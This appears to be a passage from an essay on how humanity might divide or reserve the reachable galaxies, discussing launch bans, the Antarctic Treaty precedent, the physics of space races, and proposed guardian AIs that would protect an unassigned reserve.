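The line between trade and extortion is not always clear. Ord notes that somebody who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Similarly, the owner of a galaxy might announce plans for cruelty there only because he expected an offer to abandon them. A treaty that banned cruelty everywhere would remove many opportunities for such extortion, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether that system would last.

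Rules on how owners use their galaxies are also risky because a majority could forbid what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to the criminal laws against MDMA and psychedelics in most rich countries. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good could argue that these laws ban some of the best things money can buy.

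### Promises between galaxies

Paul has to trust that Victoria is donating and that she would not have donated the same amount without their agreement. Ord considers the second problem especially hard, because contracts can't establish what someone would otherwise have done. An owner could exploit this by charging for something she already intended to do.

Even checking whether someone has kept a promise is difficult across intergalactic distances. In an example from Forethought, Earl on Earth agrees to create pure pleasure, which Andy values, and in return Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl in the Andromeda galaxy. Seen from Earth, a computer running copies of Earl would probably look much the same as one producing pleasure. If Andy cheated and somebody reported it, the news would take more than two million years to reach Earth, during which Earl would have kept his side of the bargain.

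Negotiating new terms would be just as slow. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light years across. The most distant delegates would take 55 million years to arrive, even if they travelled as digital signals, and decisions would take another 55 million years to travel back. There would be time for about 10,000 rounds in a trillion years, though Tomasik warns that cosmic expansion might reduce this number. He doubts that the congress could verify whether distant galaxies were obeying it.

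Tomasik concludes that the easiest time to make a bargain is before the first probes leave. Anna and Ben's trade would then be complete as soon as they exchanged titles, because neither would have promised anything about how to use them. Promises about use need someone there to enforce them. Forethought's proposed watchman AIs could do this for owners who asked, and Tomasik suggests settling each galaxy with a balance of factions that could keep one another in check. Without such arrangements, most of the useful trading would have to happen between the division and the first launches. A launch ban would lengthen that period and give owners time to reflect before they traded.

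### People with nothing to offer

Trade starts from what the parties already own. A digital mind or future person whom the treaty left out has nothing to offer in exchange for a galaxy, however much she might value it. A sympathetic owner could bargain for her. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a minority who care about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them better, and that this might cost very little if the majority had no strong reason to mistreat them. But the minority would have to spend its own resources to get digital minds what a fairer treaty would have given them as a right.

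Ord acknowledges that moral trade guarantees an improvement only by the standards of the people who trade. He thinks harm to outsiders is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views take part, and that people's moral views probably cluster around the truth if there is one. Neither condition held in 1700, when a planter and a slave trader could both gain from a sale in which the enslaved person had no say. More trade on those terms would have made the injustice worse.

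### A view that is growing

A small movement may receive a much smaller share in an early treaty than it would in a later one. Tomasik argues that compromises inevitably reflect power, and that a movement's power includes its potential to grow. He thinks that concern for the suffering of wild animals, for example, has few supporters now but could gain many more, so he would not accept a poor settlement on its behalf today. He compares this to founders deciding whether to accept an early offer for their company. Waiting can also go wrong. The discount company Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its stock market value was lower than that.

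Suppose 2% of people hold a certain moral view today and 30% would hold it after a century of reflection. The table shows how many of the 20 billion reachable galaxies the view's supporters would own at the end of the century, before any trade.

| When and how the claimants divide the galaxies | Share | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Now, among groups whose creeds can never change | 2% | 400 million |
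| Now, with half of the other views' galaxies going to such groups and half to individuals | 16% | 3.2 billion |
| Now, in equal shares to individuals who may change their minds | 30% | 6 billion |
| After the century, in proportion to support | 30% | 6 billion |

In the case with the 16% share, the view would have added 28% of the galaxies to its initial 2% if every owner had been free to change, but half of those additional galaxies belong to groups that cannot. When individuals own everything, an early division doesn't reduce the view's eventual share, because converts keep their galaxies. This holds only if the converts are owners. If the view spreads mainly among people whom the treaty left out, its share stays close to 2% however popular it becomes.

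Trade could make up some of the difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruists are ten times as common among people who always want more resources, for whatever purpose, as in the whole population. If the 2% who hold the view are these altruists, then people who always want more are 10% of the population, and the altruists are a fifth of them. If everyone else sold their distant galaxies and all the buyers were equally rich, the altruists would own a fifth of those galaxies, ten times their original share. If growing wealth led half of humanity to want distant galaxies, the altruists would own only 4%.

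How large a share the movement should accept today depends on its chance of growing. Suppose it has an even chance of reaching 30% and otherwise stays at 2%, so its expected share after waiting is 16%. If its members value galaxies in proportion to their number, they should refuse 2% now even if waiting carries a 50% chance of a race that leaves them with nothing, because their expected share would still be 8%. They should accept 2% only if that chance exceeds 87.5%. Members who mainly want to be sure of some galaxies would accept 2% at a much lower risk of a race.

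Larger claimants have little reason to give up part of their share for growth that they don't expect. Several small movements may each predict that they will win over 30% of humanity, but four such predictions cannot all be right. Tomasik thinks that people can sometimes foresee how moral opinion will change, but a treaty that granted shares based on such forecasts would reward confident movements as well as promising ones.

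A view's growth is also a poor measure of its merit unless the growth comes from good arguments. A view could rise from 2% to 30% because its supporters had the most persuasive AI, and an early division that kept its share at 2% would then have done some good.

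## What is lost if the race is left unsettled

Putting off a division helps only if nobody takes the galaxies in the meantime. The parties would have to keep a launch ban without knowing what any of them will eventually own. They lose almost nothing by waiting if the ban holds, but if it fails, they get the race that an early division was meant to prevent, possibly a fiercer one, because everybody will have had longer to prepare.

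Existing law provides little to build on. According to *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023), the Outer Space Treaty is the only codified international law on sovereignty beyond the solar system. Its 110 parties include every state that can reach space. But the treaty restricts sovereignty claims rather than departures, so a company with its government's permission could send a probe to another star without breaking any rule.

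### Reasons to expect a ban to hold

MacAskill gives several reasons for hope in an essay for Forethought. However, the essay is mainly about how to slow the growth of AI and industry, and the seizure of space resources is one of several examples.

A ban could be written to take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun. MacAskill thinks that governments and companies ignore proposals for governing rapid expansion into space because they consider such expansion vanishingly unlikely within 10 to 30 years. A sceptical government could therefore sign a conditional ban in the belief that it would never have to obey it. Choosing the trigger is hard, because the leading country would have a strong incentive to deny that an explosion was under way. A measurable trigger, such as the size of the space economy, leaves less room for argument.

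Governments also deal with each other repeatedly. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated. Repetition can solve this problem because a side that cheats now loses the other's cooperation later. Suppose two powers agree to limit how many launchers they build, which is worth 3 points a year to each. A power that cheats gets 5 points in the first year, but then both build freely and get 1 point a year. Over ten years, each power gets 30 points if both keep the limit, while a power that cheats at the start gets 14. MacAskill imagines this kind of cooperation over power stations, with the United States pledging to limit how many it builds each year and keeping its word, and China doing the same because almost nobody wants explosive growth.

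This kind of restraint depends on catching cheats quickly. MacAskill thinks great powers spy on each other well enough to do so, and that heavy industry is easier to watch than software because it takes time to build and changes the physical world. Dismantling Mercury, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, would be hard to hide from anyone with a telescope.

### Why it might fail anyway

A launch, unlike a power station, can leave the other parties no later chance to punish cheating. If cheating brings 1,000 points that nobody can take back, the threat of losing the 30 points from ten years of restraint will not deter anyone. Repeated dealings can help maintain a limit on preparations, but they do little to restrain a party that is ready to launch.

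The parties might be ready sooner than a ban's supporters would like. Each of Armstrong and Sandberg's lightest probes takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ joules to launch, including the energy the launcher wastes. Ord puts humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion watts, so launching one probe would take all of it for about a day, and launching the 40 probes meant for a single galaxy would take six weeks, which nobody could do in secret. But if a peaceful energy industry grew until it captured a thousandth of the Sun's output, anyone who controlled it and had the probes and launchers could target all four billion galaxies in the design within 17 days. Inspectors would have to notice the diversion of power sooner than that, and somebody would have to be able to stop it.

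Instead of building a swarm at home, a cheat might send one replicator to a nearby star, where it could build a swarm out of the inspectors' reach and launch from there. MacAskill suggests that new space laws might permit travel beyond the solar system only for verified scientific purposes. That exception would have to be very strict, since a 30-gram instrument and a 30-gram replicator could look much alike.

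A secret launch would not always win, however, because a faster probe can overtake a slower one. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives the condition. If the first probe travels a distance L at speed v₁, a probe that leaves d years later at speed v₂ still arrives first when

L/v₁ > d + L/v₂.

Over a billion light years, a probe can make up for a year's delay by travelling faster by about a billionth of light speed. Suppose a cheat sends a probe to Andromeda at 99% of light speed. A rival's probe travelling at 99.5% would need about 50% more energy, but it could leave more than 12,000 years later and still arrive first.

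Dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can safely travel. Once everyone can build probes that reach that limit, a later probe can't overtake an earlier one, and a week's head start could decide who owns a galaxy. A launch ban is therefore hardest to keep once the technology has matured. It is easier to keep while probes are still improving, because a faster probe launched later could overtake an early one and make its launch a waste.

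Political interests also work against a ban. 80,000 Hours warn that seriously delaying activity in space might need more international agreement than is feasible, because private companies see a large and growing industry there and governments worry about reconnaissance and about adversaries dominating space. This is one reason they favour settling property rules in advance.

### The weaker party's problem

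Openness makes a ban easier to enforce, but it also lets the parties see who would win if the ban ended. Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time with mature technology. If each can see what the other is doing, the richer group can take everything by sending a probe of the same mass to every destination its rival has chosen and using its extra energy to make that probe faster. The poorer group might give up most of its targets and send a few very fast probes, but the richer one can copy that too. A modest advantage in resources could therefore win nearly all of the galaxies, at least until both sides reach the speed limit and each probe's success depends more on chance.

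A weaker party that expects this has a reason to launch early and in secret, while a stronger party has a reason to let the ban lapse. Every party has a reason to become the stronger one before the ban lapses, because power will affect the terms of any later division as well as the result of a race, as the two-claimant model showed. The LessWrong essay *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* suggests that people who expected to keep forever whatever they held when AGI arrived might take reckless bets, cut corners and fight anything that could delay their payday, including safety measures. Governments could behave the same way as the end of a launch ban approaches.

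### What happened in Antarctica

A ban of roughly this kind has succeeded on Earth. By the 1950s, seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. In 1952, Argentines at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party coming ashore. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to make them.

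These nine countries and three others signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Article IV froze the dispute without settling it. By signing, a country neither gave up its own claim nor recognised anybody else's. While the treaty is in force, nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a country does on the continent can support or weaken a claim. This removed much of the reason to race, because building more bases gave a country no legal advantage.

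The freeze has lasted more than sixty years, through the Cold War and a serious attempt to open the continent to industry. In the 1980s the parties negotiated rules for mining, but Australia and France refused to ratify them, and in 1991 the parties agreed to ban mining instead. Some jockeying over claims continued during the freeze. Argentina, apparently hoping that a native-born Argentine would strengthen its case, flew a pregnant woman to its base at Hope Bay, where she gave birth in January 1978.

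Governments could copy Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty by agreeing that no probe launched during a ban will ever give anyone legal title. But Antarctica was cold, remote and expensive, no country expected to dominate the world by owning it, and none could have taken all of it with one secret voyage. The treaty also lets each of the main parties inspect any station at any time, and a state that broke the rules would still be within reach of other states, which could blockade its ships or cut off its trade. Nobody could inspect or blockade a probe travelling at close to light speed, and under defence dominance its owner would not need legal title to keep what it found.

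The Antarctic case is good evidence that rivals can leave ownership open for decades when they give up little by holding back, but weak evidence that they would do so when one breach could win nearly everything. A launch ban would most resemble the Antarctic Treaty while nobody could yet launch, which is a reason to sign it then.

### How much a race would waste

If a ban failed, the damage would depend partly on what the racers used up to get ahead. The economist Robin Hanson's 1998 paper "Burning the Cosmic Commons" gives the classic warning. As Sandberg summarises it, competition pushes an expanding species to use more and more of what it finds for further expansion. Suppose each thrifty colony founds two new colonies and each spendthrift colony founds four. Spendthrift colonies would outnumber thrifty ones by two to one after one generation and by about a thousand to one after ten, so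 most of the frontier would belong to settlers who turn whatever they reach into fuel.

Sandberg doubts that settlement would have to go this way. Hanson's settlers travel in short hops, which gives selection many generations to act, whereas probes launched from the solar system straight to distant galaxies reproduce for very few generations.

Going faster also soon means giving up many probes for little extra speed. In Sandberg's model, a civilisation turns a fraction f of its material into probes and converts the rest entirely into energy to launch them. The probes then travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. If half the material goes into probes, they reach 87% of light speed. If a tenth does, they reach 99.5%, which is about 15% faster with four fifths fewer probes. Even very fast settlement would use little matter compared with what it gained. One solar system's worth of matter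 could send thousands of tonnes of probes at 96% of light speed towards every star in the reachable universe.

Sandberg concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste significant resources, unless rivals who have reached the speed limit try to win by sending ever more probes. Forethought considers the amount of waste unclear because nobody knows how feasible it is to harvest most of a star's energy quickly. In the worst case, racing could use up much of the future's possible value and favour groups with "locust" values, who aim only to acquire and consume.

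A civilisation with decent values need not expand much more slowly than locusts, though. If it wants to fill its galaxies with happy lives, it can send the same kind of probe as one that only wants to spread, with a few more instructions in memory. If those instructions slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light year, or about four days, behind over ten billion light years. The civilisation could expand almost as fast as the locusts until there was nothing left to reach, and only then spend its resources on welfare. The delay would eventually matter if the reachable universe had no edge, but cosmic expansion stops both from reaching new galaxies before then.

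This strategy requires enormous patience, and a civilisation following it would have to burn as much as its rivals until the race ended. Both sides must also start together, because a civilisation that reflects for fifty years before launching falls fifty light years behind, rather than a hundredth of one. So the argument is somewhat reassuring about a race among equals, but it offers little reassurance to people who would obey a ban while others broke it.

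They might instead launch first and think afterwards. Light reaches Andromeda about 25,000 years sooner than a probe moving at 99% of light speed, so the senders could tell the probe to wait for orders and then spend 25,000 years deciding what those orders should be. The winner of a race could therefore hold a long reflection. But nobody else would have a vote in it, and a winner who had just taken the universe by surprise might see little need to reflect.

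Sandberg worries more about what happens after arrival, when settlements are too far apart to enforce agreements with each other. He cites an argument that the universe's resources will be far more useful in the distant future, when space is colder and each unit of energy can support more computation. On that view, settlers who felt pressure to use everything early could get 10³⁰ times less computation from it. Physicists dispute the reasoning behind this figure, but if it is even roughly right, the fuel burned during the race is trivial by comparison.

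A hurried expansion might also be dangerous for everyone. Forethought cites Jordan Stone's catalogue of ways one reckless civilisation might destroy all the others. For example, it might trigger a vacuum collapse that spread at the speed of light and destroyed all particles in its path. Nobody knows whether physics allows this. If it does, and each of 20 billion settled galaxies had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it, a disaster would be almost certain, and punishment afterwards would be useless.

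Forethought therefore suggests waiting until technology is close to its limits before sending probes, so that the watchman AIs on board can recognize the dangers they must guard against. These AIs could also enforce rules against wasteful racing. But a launch ban is hardest to maintain at the end of technological progress. Dividing the universe would also not remove the danger by itself, since someone allotted a galaxy could destroy the universe as easily as someone who seized one.

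### Whether the main contest comes earlier

Some writers on space governance think the competition for galaxies will hardly matter because somebody will already have won an earlier contest. They expect a contest for control of Earth, decided by AI and self-replicating machines, and then, if nobody wins that, a contest for the Sun's energy. There would be a real race for the galaxies only if several powers survived both.

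The energy figures make this plausible. A thousandth of the Sun's output is more than 30 billion times what humanity uses now. A swarm of collectors that powers its own construction grows exponentially, so a small head start becomes a large lead. If the swarm doubled every year, a rival who began five years late would need to start with 32 times as much equipment to draw level. The leader could shade the rival's collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun, or attack the rival's probes as they tried to leave.

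Sandberg's analysis supports the same order of events. In one example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away and arrives in 240 years. A poorer group would take 361 years by the direct route, but it first gathers material from closer systems and uses it all for one fast trip. It can arrive in 214 years if it spends between about 7 and 40 years gathering. Whoever controls the nearby resources tends to win the distant ones, and the nearest large resource for humanity is the Sun.

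It is less clear that one party could capture the Sun's energy before the others reacted. A company mining asteroids might build solar collectors on the far side of the Sun, or turn them edge-on to Earth so that telescopes could hardly see them, and claim they were only powering its mines. But a self-replicating industry in deep space would probably require a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to hide. Growth on Earth might also decide the race before anyone built a swarm of collectors.

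If the main contest does come earlier, dividing the galaxies may have little effect on it. A guaranteed share would calm a government that wanted the Sun's energy mainly to reach other galaxies, but not one that feared a rival with billions of times its own power. Great powers have always competed for military and economic advantage for reasons unrelated to other galaxies. A treaty would also bind the winner only if someone else could still enforce it.

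A party that controlled the solar system could also ignore a launch ban. Both agreements would be much safer with a limit on how much of the Sun's energy any party may use. The limit would also give inspectors more warning. With only the sunlight that falls on Earth, the launch programme that takes 17 days with a thousandth of the Sun's output would take about 90,000 years. A cheat could still send a single replicator to another star, but it would have to build its swarm there before it could do much more.

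### What the delay itself costs

Waiting causes very little physical loss. Ord calculates that about three galaxies move out of reach each year, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. The first two rows of the table use this annual rate, and the others give Ord's own figures.

| Length of delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000002% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% |
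| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

Delay puts thousands of stars out of reach every second. But a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes probes faster by one part in five billion, or improves what people do with each galaxy by the same fraction. These proportions hardly change for slower probes, as long as they travel at more than about 2% of light speed.

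Delay also loses far less than extinction would. If humanity dies out before it settles anything, it loses every galaxy, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as 1% of the reachable universe. Cosmic expansion takes about 50 million years to put that much out of reach. A more cautious calculation also counts the starlight that goes unused during the delay. If galaxies stayed useful for only a billion years, each year of delay would waste a billionth of their value, and the one-point reduction would still be worth a delay of ten million years.

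These comparisons assume that future lives count as much as present ones. Someone who cares only about people alive today has more reason to hurry, because many of them will die before any benefits arrive. But a launch ban need not slow medicine, and nobody can reach Andromeda in less than 2.5 million years of Earth time. People alive today would first need much longer lives, and the solar system's resources would be ample for that.

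Waiting a century therefore loses almost none of the reachable universe. The serious risk is that the ban breaks down, or that someone seizes power while it lasts.

### How likely would failure have to be?

A simple rule shows how large a risk of failure is worth taking. Let 0 stand for a worthless future and 1 for the best possible one. On this scale, D is the value of dividing the galaxies now, R is the value of a successful reflection followed by a division, and B is the value of a race. If the ban fails with probability q, and failure leads to a race, waiting has an expected value of (1 − q)R + qB. This is greater than D when

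q < (R − D)/(R − B).

Suppose D is 0.4, R is 0.7 and B is 0.2. The threshold is then 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, so waiting is better as long as the ban has less than a 60% chance of failing. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody can reliably measure any of them. In the table, one number changes at a time.

| Assumption | D | R | B | Waiting is better if the chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
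| Starting example | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 60% |
| An early division goes better | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 20% |
| An early division goes worse | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Reflection achieves more | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 71% |
| Reflection achieves less | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 33% |
| A race destroys all value | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 43% |
| A race is only slightly worse than dividing | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 86% |

The threshold is very sensitive to D, which depends on the kind of division claimants would sign. If billions of people received unconditional titles and could go on revising their values, D might be as high as 0.65. Waiting would then be better only if the ban had less than a 10% chance of failing. A division among unchangeable creeds would have a much lower D, which would justify waiting even if the ban were far more likely to fail.

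The formula also assumes that reflection succeeds whenever the ban holds. Suppose reflection has only an even chance of success, and that the claimants otherwise end up with the division they could have had at the start. The expected value of a ban that holds then falls from 0.7 to 0.55, and the threshold falls from 60% to about 43%. If reflection has a one-in-five chance of success, the threshold is 23%.

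The longer the ban must last, the harder these thresholds are to meet. To keep the total risk of failure below 60%, the annual risk must stay below 4.5% for a twenty-year ban, 0.9% for a century, and about one in 11,000 for 10,000 years. The Antarctic Treaty shows that a treaty with lower stakes can hold for twenty years, and perhaps for a century. No political agreement has lasted anywhere near 10,000 years.

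An early contest for the Sun does not necessarily change the comparison. If someone is going to take over the solar system and ignore every agreement, the result is the same whether or not the claimants have divided the galaxies. That possibility makes the choice less important but does not change the threshold. It would be a reason against waiting only if dividing the galaxies made such a takeover less likely than a ban would.

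A division can also fail. If it is as likely to fail as a ban, and both failures lead to the same race, waiting is better whenever R is greater than D, however high the risk. With the starting values, waiting is better as long as the ban is at least 40% as likely to hold as the division. For example, a ban with a 40% chance of holding would be better than a division with a 90% chance.

The argument for dividing first works only if a division would be much more stable than a ban, or nearly as good as what reflection would produce. Secure shares would give every claimant something to lose, unlike a ban without shares. But a ban would be easier to police, because any unauthorised probe leaving the solar system would violate it. Once owners may travel to their own galaxies, inspectors would have to check where each of billions of probes is going and make sure that none changes course after leaving.

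## Holding part of the cosmos in reserve

A launch ban that gives no one a share may collapse, while a treaty that divides every galaxy leaves nothing for the people it wronged. One compromise is to allot just enough now that nobody gains by racing, and to hold the rest in reserve to be decided on later. Claimants might agree to this easily, since most could never use more than a tiny fraction of what is out there, but it is not obvious how much they would leave in reserve or what would stop them from taking it afterwards.

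### Calendars, shells and ladders

The *AI 2040* supplement's plan would release a tenth of cosmic resources now and further tenths after a century and a millennium. In July 2026, a critic on LessWrong proposed releasing them by distance instead. Claimants would divide everything within 1,000 light years of Earth now, and some later competition or civic process would assign each further shell 1,000 light years thick. The critic admits that this idea took only a few minutes' thought and that better ones surely exist.

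The two plans give away very different amounts at the start. A tenth of the reachable universe is two billion galaxies, or one for every four people alive. The first shell, the sphere within 1,000 light years, holds roughly ten million stars, or one for every 800 people. *If the stars were given out today* multiplies Ord's 20 billion galaxies by the common estimate of 100 billion stars in each, which gives 2 × 10²¹ stars. The first shell holds about five parts in a million billion of that total.

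Later shells are much larger, and the outermost would contain about 3,600 galaxies. There would be 16.5 million shells in all. Cosmic expansion would carry about 0.3% of the galaxies out of reach before they were released if one shell were opened each year, and more than a quarter if one were opened each century.

A reader of Forethought's essay on watchman AIs suggests raising everyone's resources tenfold, looking at what went wrong, and only then raising them tenfold again. Measured by energy, it would take 13 or 14 such steps to get from humanity's present use to the whole output of the Sun, and about 21 more to get from one star to all of them. Most of the mistakes would then happen while everybody still lived close together. The plan also fits the view of a commenter on *For A Deep Reflection*, who distrusts long chains of moral reasoning that nobody checks against experience and would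 rather reflect while expanding. Under this plan, people would reach a tenth of the universe only at the second-to-last step, whereas the *AI 2040* calendar starts with a tenth.

An older proposal, *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019), argues for limiting development to an eighth of the solar system. It warns of "super-exploitation", the point at which industries that depend on new resources can no longer readily find any. The limit is so low because growth is exponential. An economy that has used an eighth of its resources needs only three more doublings to use them all, which takes 60 years if its use doubles every 20. A limit of one half would leave 20 years to change course.

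### How large the reserve can be

The two-claimant model gives an upper limit. Let r be the fraction of the galaxies in reserve, and suppose that both sides count it as worth nothing to them. They split the rest equally, so each gets (1 − r)/2. The leader still wins a race with probability p, and a race still destroys a fraction c of the prize. If the leader values galaxies in proportion to their number, it signs when (1 − r)/2 ≥ p(1 − c), which means

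r ≤ 1 − 2p(1 − c).

With p = 0.6 and c = 0.2, the leader will accept a reserve of at most 4%, because it would barely have accepted an equal split of everything. If a race would destroy half of the prize, the limit rises to 40%.

Diminishing returns help a great deal. Suppose the leader values its holdings by their square root, so that four times as many galaxies are worth twice as much. It then signs when √((1 − r)/2) ≥ p√(1 − c), and the limit becomes

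r ≤ 1 − 2p²(1 − c).

With p = 0.6 and c = 0.2, this is about 0.42, ten times the earlier figure. The last column of the table uses the logarithmic values from Forethought's example, in which the loser of the race keeps one unit out of 10,000.

| Leader's chance of winning | Proportional value, 20% burned | Proportional value, half burned | Square-root value, 20% burned | Logarithmic value, nothing burned |
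|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 4% | 40% | 42% | 95% |
| 70% | none | 30% | 22% | 87% |
| 90% | none | 10% | none | 20% |

The equal split is part of the problem. If the treaty gave each side only the minimum it would accept, proportional claimants could leave a reserve of c whatever the odds. With p = 0.6 and c = 0.2, the leader would take 48%, the rival 32%, and 20% would remain. So a treaty can secure a larger reserve by giving the stronger side a larger share, but this brings back the scramble for bargaining position before the signing.

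By this test, the *AI 2040* calendar would require leaders to give up a lot. With 90% in reserve, each of two powers would start with 5%. A leader with logarithmic values would accept 5% until its chance of winning reached about 67%. A leader with proportional values and a 60% chance would accept only if a race would consume about 92% of everything. The first 1,000 light years would satisfy neither kind of leader, though they might satisfy people who want a long and comfortable life near home.

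In practice claimants will expect something from the reserve, and this changes the result. Let e be the fraction of the reserve that the leader expects to receive eventually. With proportional values, the limit becomes

r ≤ (1/2 − p(1 − c)) / (1/2 − e).

With p = 0.6 and c = 0.2 again, a leader that expects to get a quarter of the reserve will accept a reserve of up to 8%. If it expects 40%, it will accept up to 20%, and if it expects 48%, it will accept a reserve of any size. The great powers could therefore easily agree to a calendar if they expect to take most of each instalment, but such a reserve would mostly go to the same owners later. A reserve that might really go to somebody else has to be small, unless returns diminish strongly or a race would be very destructive.

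### Competition for the later rounds

People would have a reason to compete for the reserved galaxies under whatever rule distributes them. If the rule allocates galaxies by population, people can gain a larger share by multiplying. One reader told the LessWrong critic that cloning would quickly break the scheme, as would raising large numbers of children to share one's aims, perhaps in secret. Another thought some people were already raising children this way openly. Digital copying would be faster still. If someone doubled the number of her copies every three years, they would outnumber today's humanity within a century, before the calendar's second instalment was due.

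The critic answered that the law could treat all of a person's clones as one claimant. Forcing children to adopt their parents' aims might also violate the universal rights that *AI 2040* proposes. These replies deal with only the crudest cases. A copy who has lived apart for ninety years has her own memories, friends and opinions, and refusing her a share starts to resemble the exclusions of 1700. Parents can also pass on their beliefs without force.

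A stricter remedy would fix the claims on every later round at the signing. Each person alive then would get one claim, to be split among their heirs and copies, so nobody could manipulate the reserve by multiplying. But new kinds of beings with no ancestor among the original claimants would get nothing, and providing for them is much of the reason to have a reserve.

If the rule rewards power or wealth, the waste could be severe. In Gordon Tullock's standard economic model of contests, each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. With n equal contestants and a prize worth V, each spends V(n − 1)/n². Two powers would together spend half the prize's value, and ten would spend 90%. Fighting over the reserve could therefore waste more than the race it was meant to prevent. The critic wants any later contest to leave everyone better off, for example by rewarding useful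 work, but does not say how to design such a contest.

The early rounds also affect the later ones. If even a one-year delay in starting to grow would be decisive, as a commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thinks, people who receive nothing in the first round would enter the next one too far behind to catch up. The critic says later rounds would need some adjustment to stay fair, and argues that repeated rounds at least let people fix flaws as they appear, which a single award does not. That is a real advantage, but whoever profits from a flaw in one round will have more resources to defend it before the next, so the first round should be as equal as the great powers will accept.

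### Guarding what nobody owns

The model assumes that nobody can take the reserve. Without a guard, the claimants would collect their allotments and then race for the rest. If 90% of all resources were in reserve and the race wasted a fifth of that, they would lose 18% of the total, only slightly less than the 20% they would lose in a race for everything.

If the great powers guard the reserve jointly, each can block the other from taking it, but they can still agree to split it between themselves. Suppose two powers each own 30% of the reachable universe and the remaining 40% is in reserve. Each could raise its share to 50% simply by amending the treaty. Both would gain at the expense of people who had no part in the negotiations and might not exist yet. An ordinary division is less vulnerable to such a deal because every galaxy has an owner who would object to losing it.

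A guard independent of the claimants would have to be stronger than any of them, and could then seize the reserve itself. The watchman AIs that Forethought proposes could guard the reserve. They would hold overwhelming power in each colony but accept rule changes from legitimate authorities, for instance after a vote by everyone. This is the main weakness for a reserve, since claimants could take it through a lawful rule change. The guard's designers could have it accept warnings about new dangers at any time but refuse any change to the reserve's ownership before a set date, or without the consent of people who hold no allotment.

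Forethought also worries that a bug shared by all the watchmen would be catastrophic, while using many different designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Suppose each design has a one in a thousand chance of a fatal flaw. A single design used everywhere carries a 0.1% chance of losing the whole reserve. With a thousand unrelated designs, each guarding a thousandth of the reserve, at least one will probably fail (a 63% chance), but the typical loss is only a thousandth. Varied designs are therefore safer for protecting property, but they are the wrong choice for preventing someone from destroying the universe, since a single failure would be enough to allow it. A watchman with both duties might need one shared system for the gravest dangers and a varied one for everything else.

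No one knows whether such a guardian can be built. Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the guardian could enforce only a narrow code. A limited term, renewable by agreement, might make a guardian easier to accept. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* cites as a precedent Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped to bring other countries in. Talks on permanent agreements started after five years, and the agreements took effect four years later. Unlike Intelsat, the reserve could lose galaxies in a gap between agreements, so its guardian would need a successor in place before its term ended.

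### Getting to the distant galaxies in time

Cosmic expansion is too slow to be a reason to send probes to the reserve in the first thousand years. While everyone still lives around the Sun, a launch ban provides most of the protection the reserve needs, because anyone trying to seize part of it would have to leave from the solar system.

Settlement changes this. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* argues that the first craft to colonise another star would probably set off a self-sustaining expansion. If people settled the first 1,000 light years, they could launch craft at the reserve from some ten million stars, each with enough energy to reach billions of galaxies. Forethought warns against sending settlers before watchmen, since the settlers might outrun or overpower them. So the claimants must either keep everyone at home until they have assigned the reserve, or send carriers to occupy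 it on nobody's behalf.

A carrier would be a probe that defends an unassigned galaxy while it waits, possibly for a very long time, for orders from Earth. A carrier travelling at 99% of light speed could reach about 97% of the galaxies that light can reach, and the farthest of these could still receive signals sent from Earth up to roughly 150 million years after the carrier left. Nearer galaxies would stay in contact for longer. In the discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, one commenter expects the Local Group, the small cluster containing the Milky Way and Andromeda, to lose all contact with the rest of the universe in 100 to 150 billion years. After that, no order from Earth could reach a carrier outside the Local Group.

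Each carrier therefore needs a default action in case no valid order ever comes, and choosing that default at launch is itself a decision about how to allot the galaxy. If unclaimed galaxies passed to the original claimants, those claimants would gain by blocking every decision about the reserve. A default that benefits nobody with a veto, such as leaving the galaxy untouched, would remove that incentive. Carriers also make the power to sign orders extremely valuable, because anyone who stole it would control the reserve without having to launch any probes.

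### Who should receive the reserve

The simplest method is a later vote, whose effect depends on who may take part. If only the holders of the first allotments and their heirs can vote, they will probably award the reserve to themselves, and the vote will merely postpone the original division. An open vote could give shares to groups the signatories overlooked, but it would face the copying problem, and a bare majority could take the whole reserve. Requiring broad agreement would protect minorities but would let a few holdouts keep the reserve closed.

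Another method divides the reserve among moral views in proportion to their support after reflection. In the earlier example, 2% of people hold a view today and 30% would hold it after a century. If every group that received an early share kept its creed forever, the view's supporters would eventually own 2% of the part divided early and 30% of the reserve.

| Reserve | View's final share | Galaxies |
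|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 400 million |
| 4% | 3.1% | 620 million |
| 40% | 13.2% | 2.6 billion |
| 90% | 27.2% | 5.4 billion |

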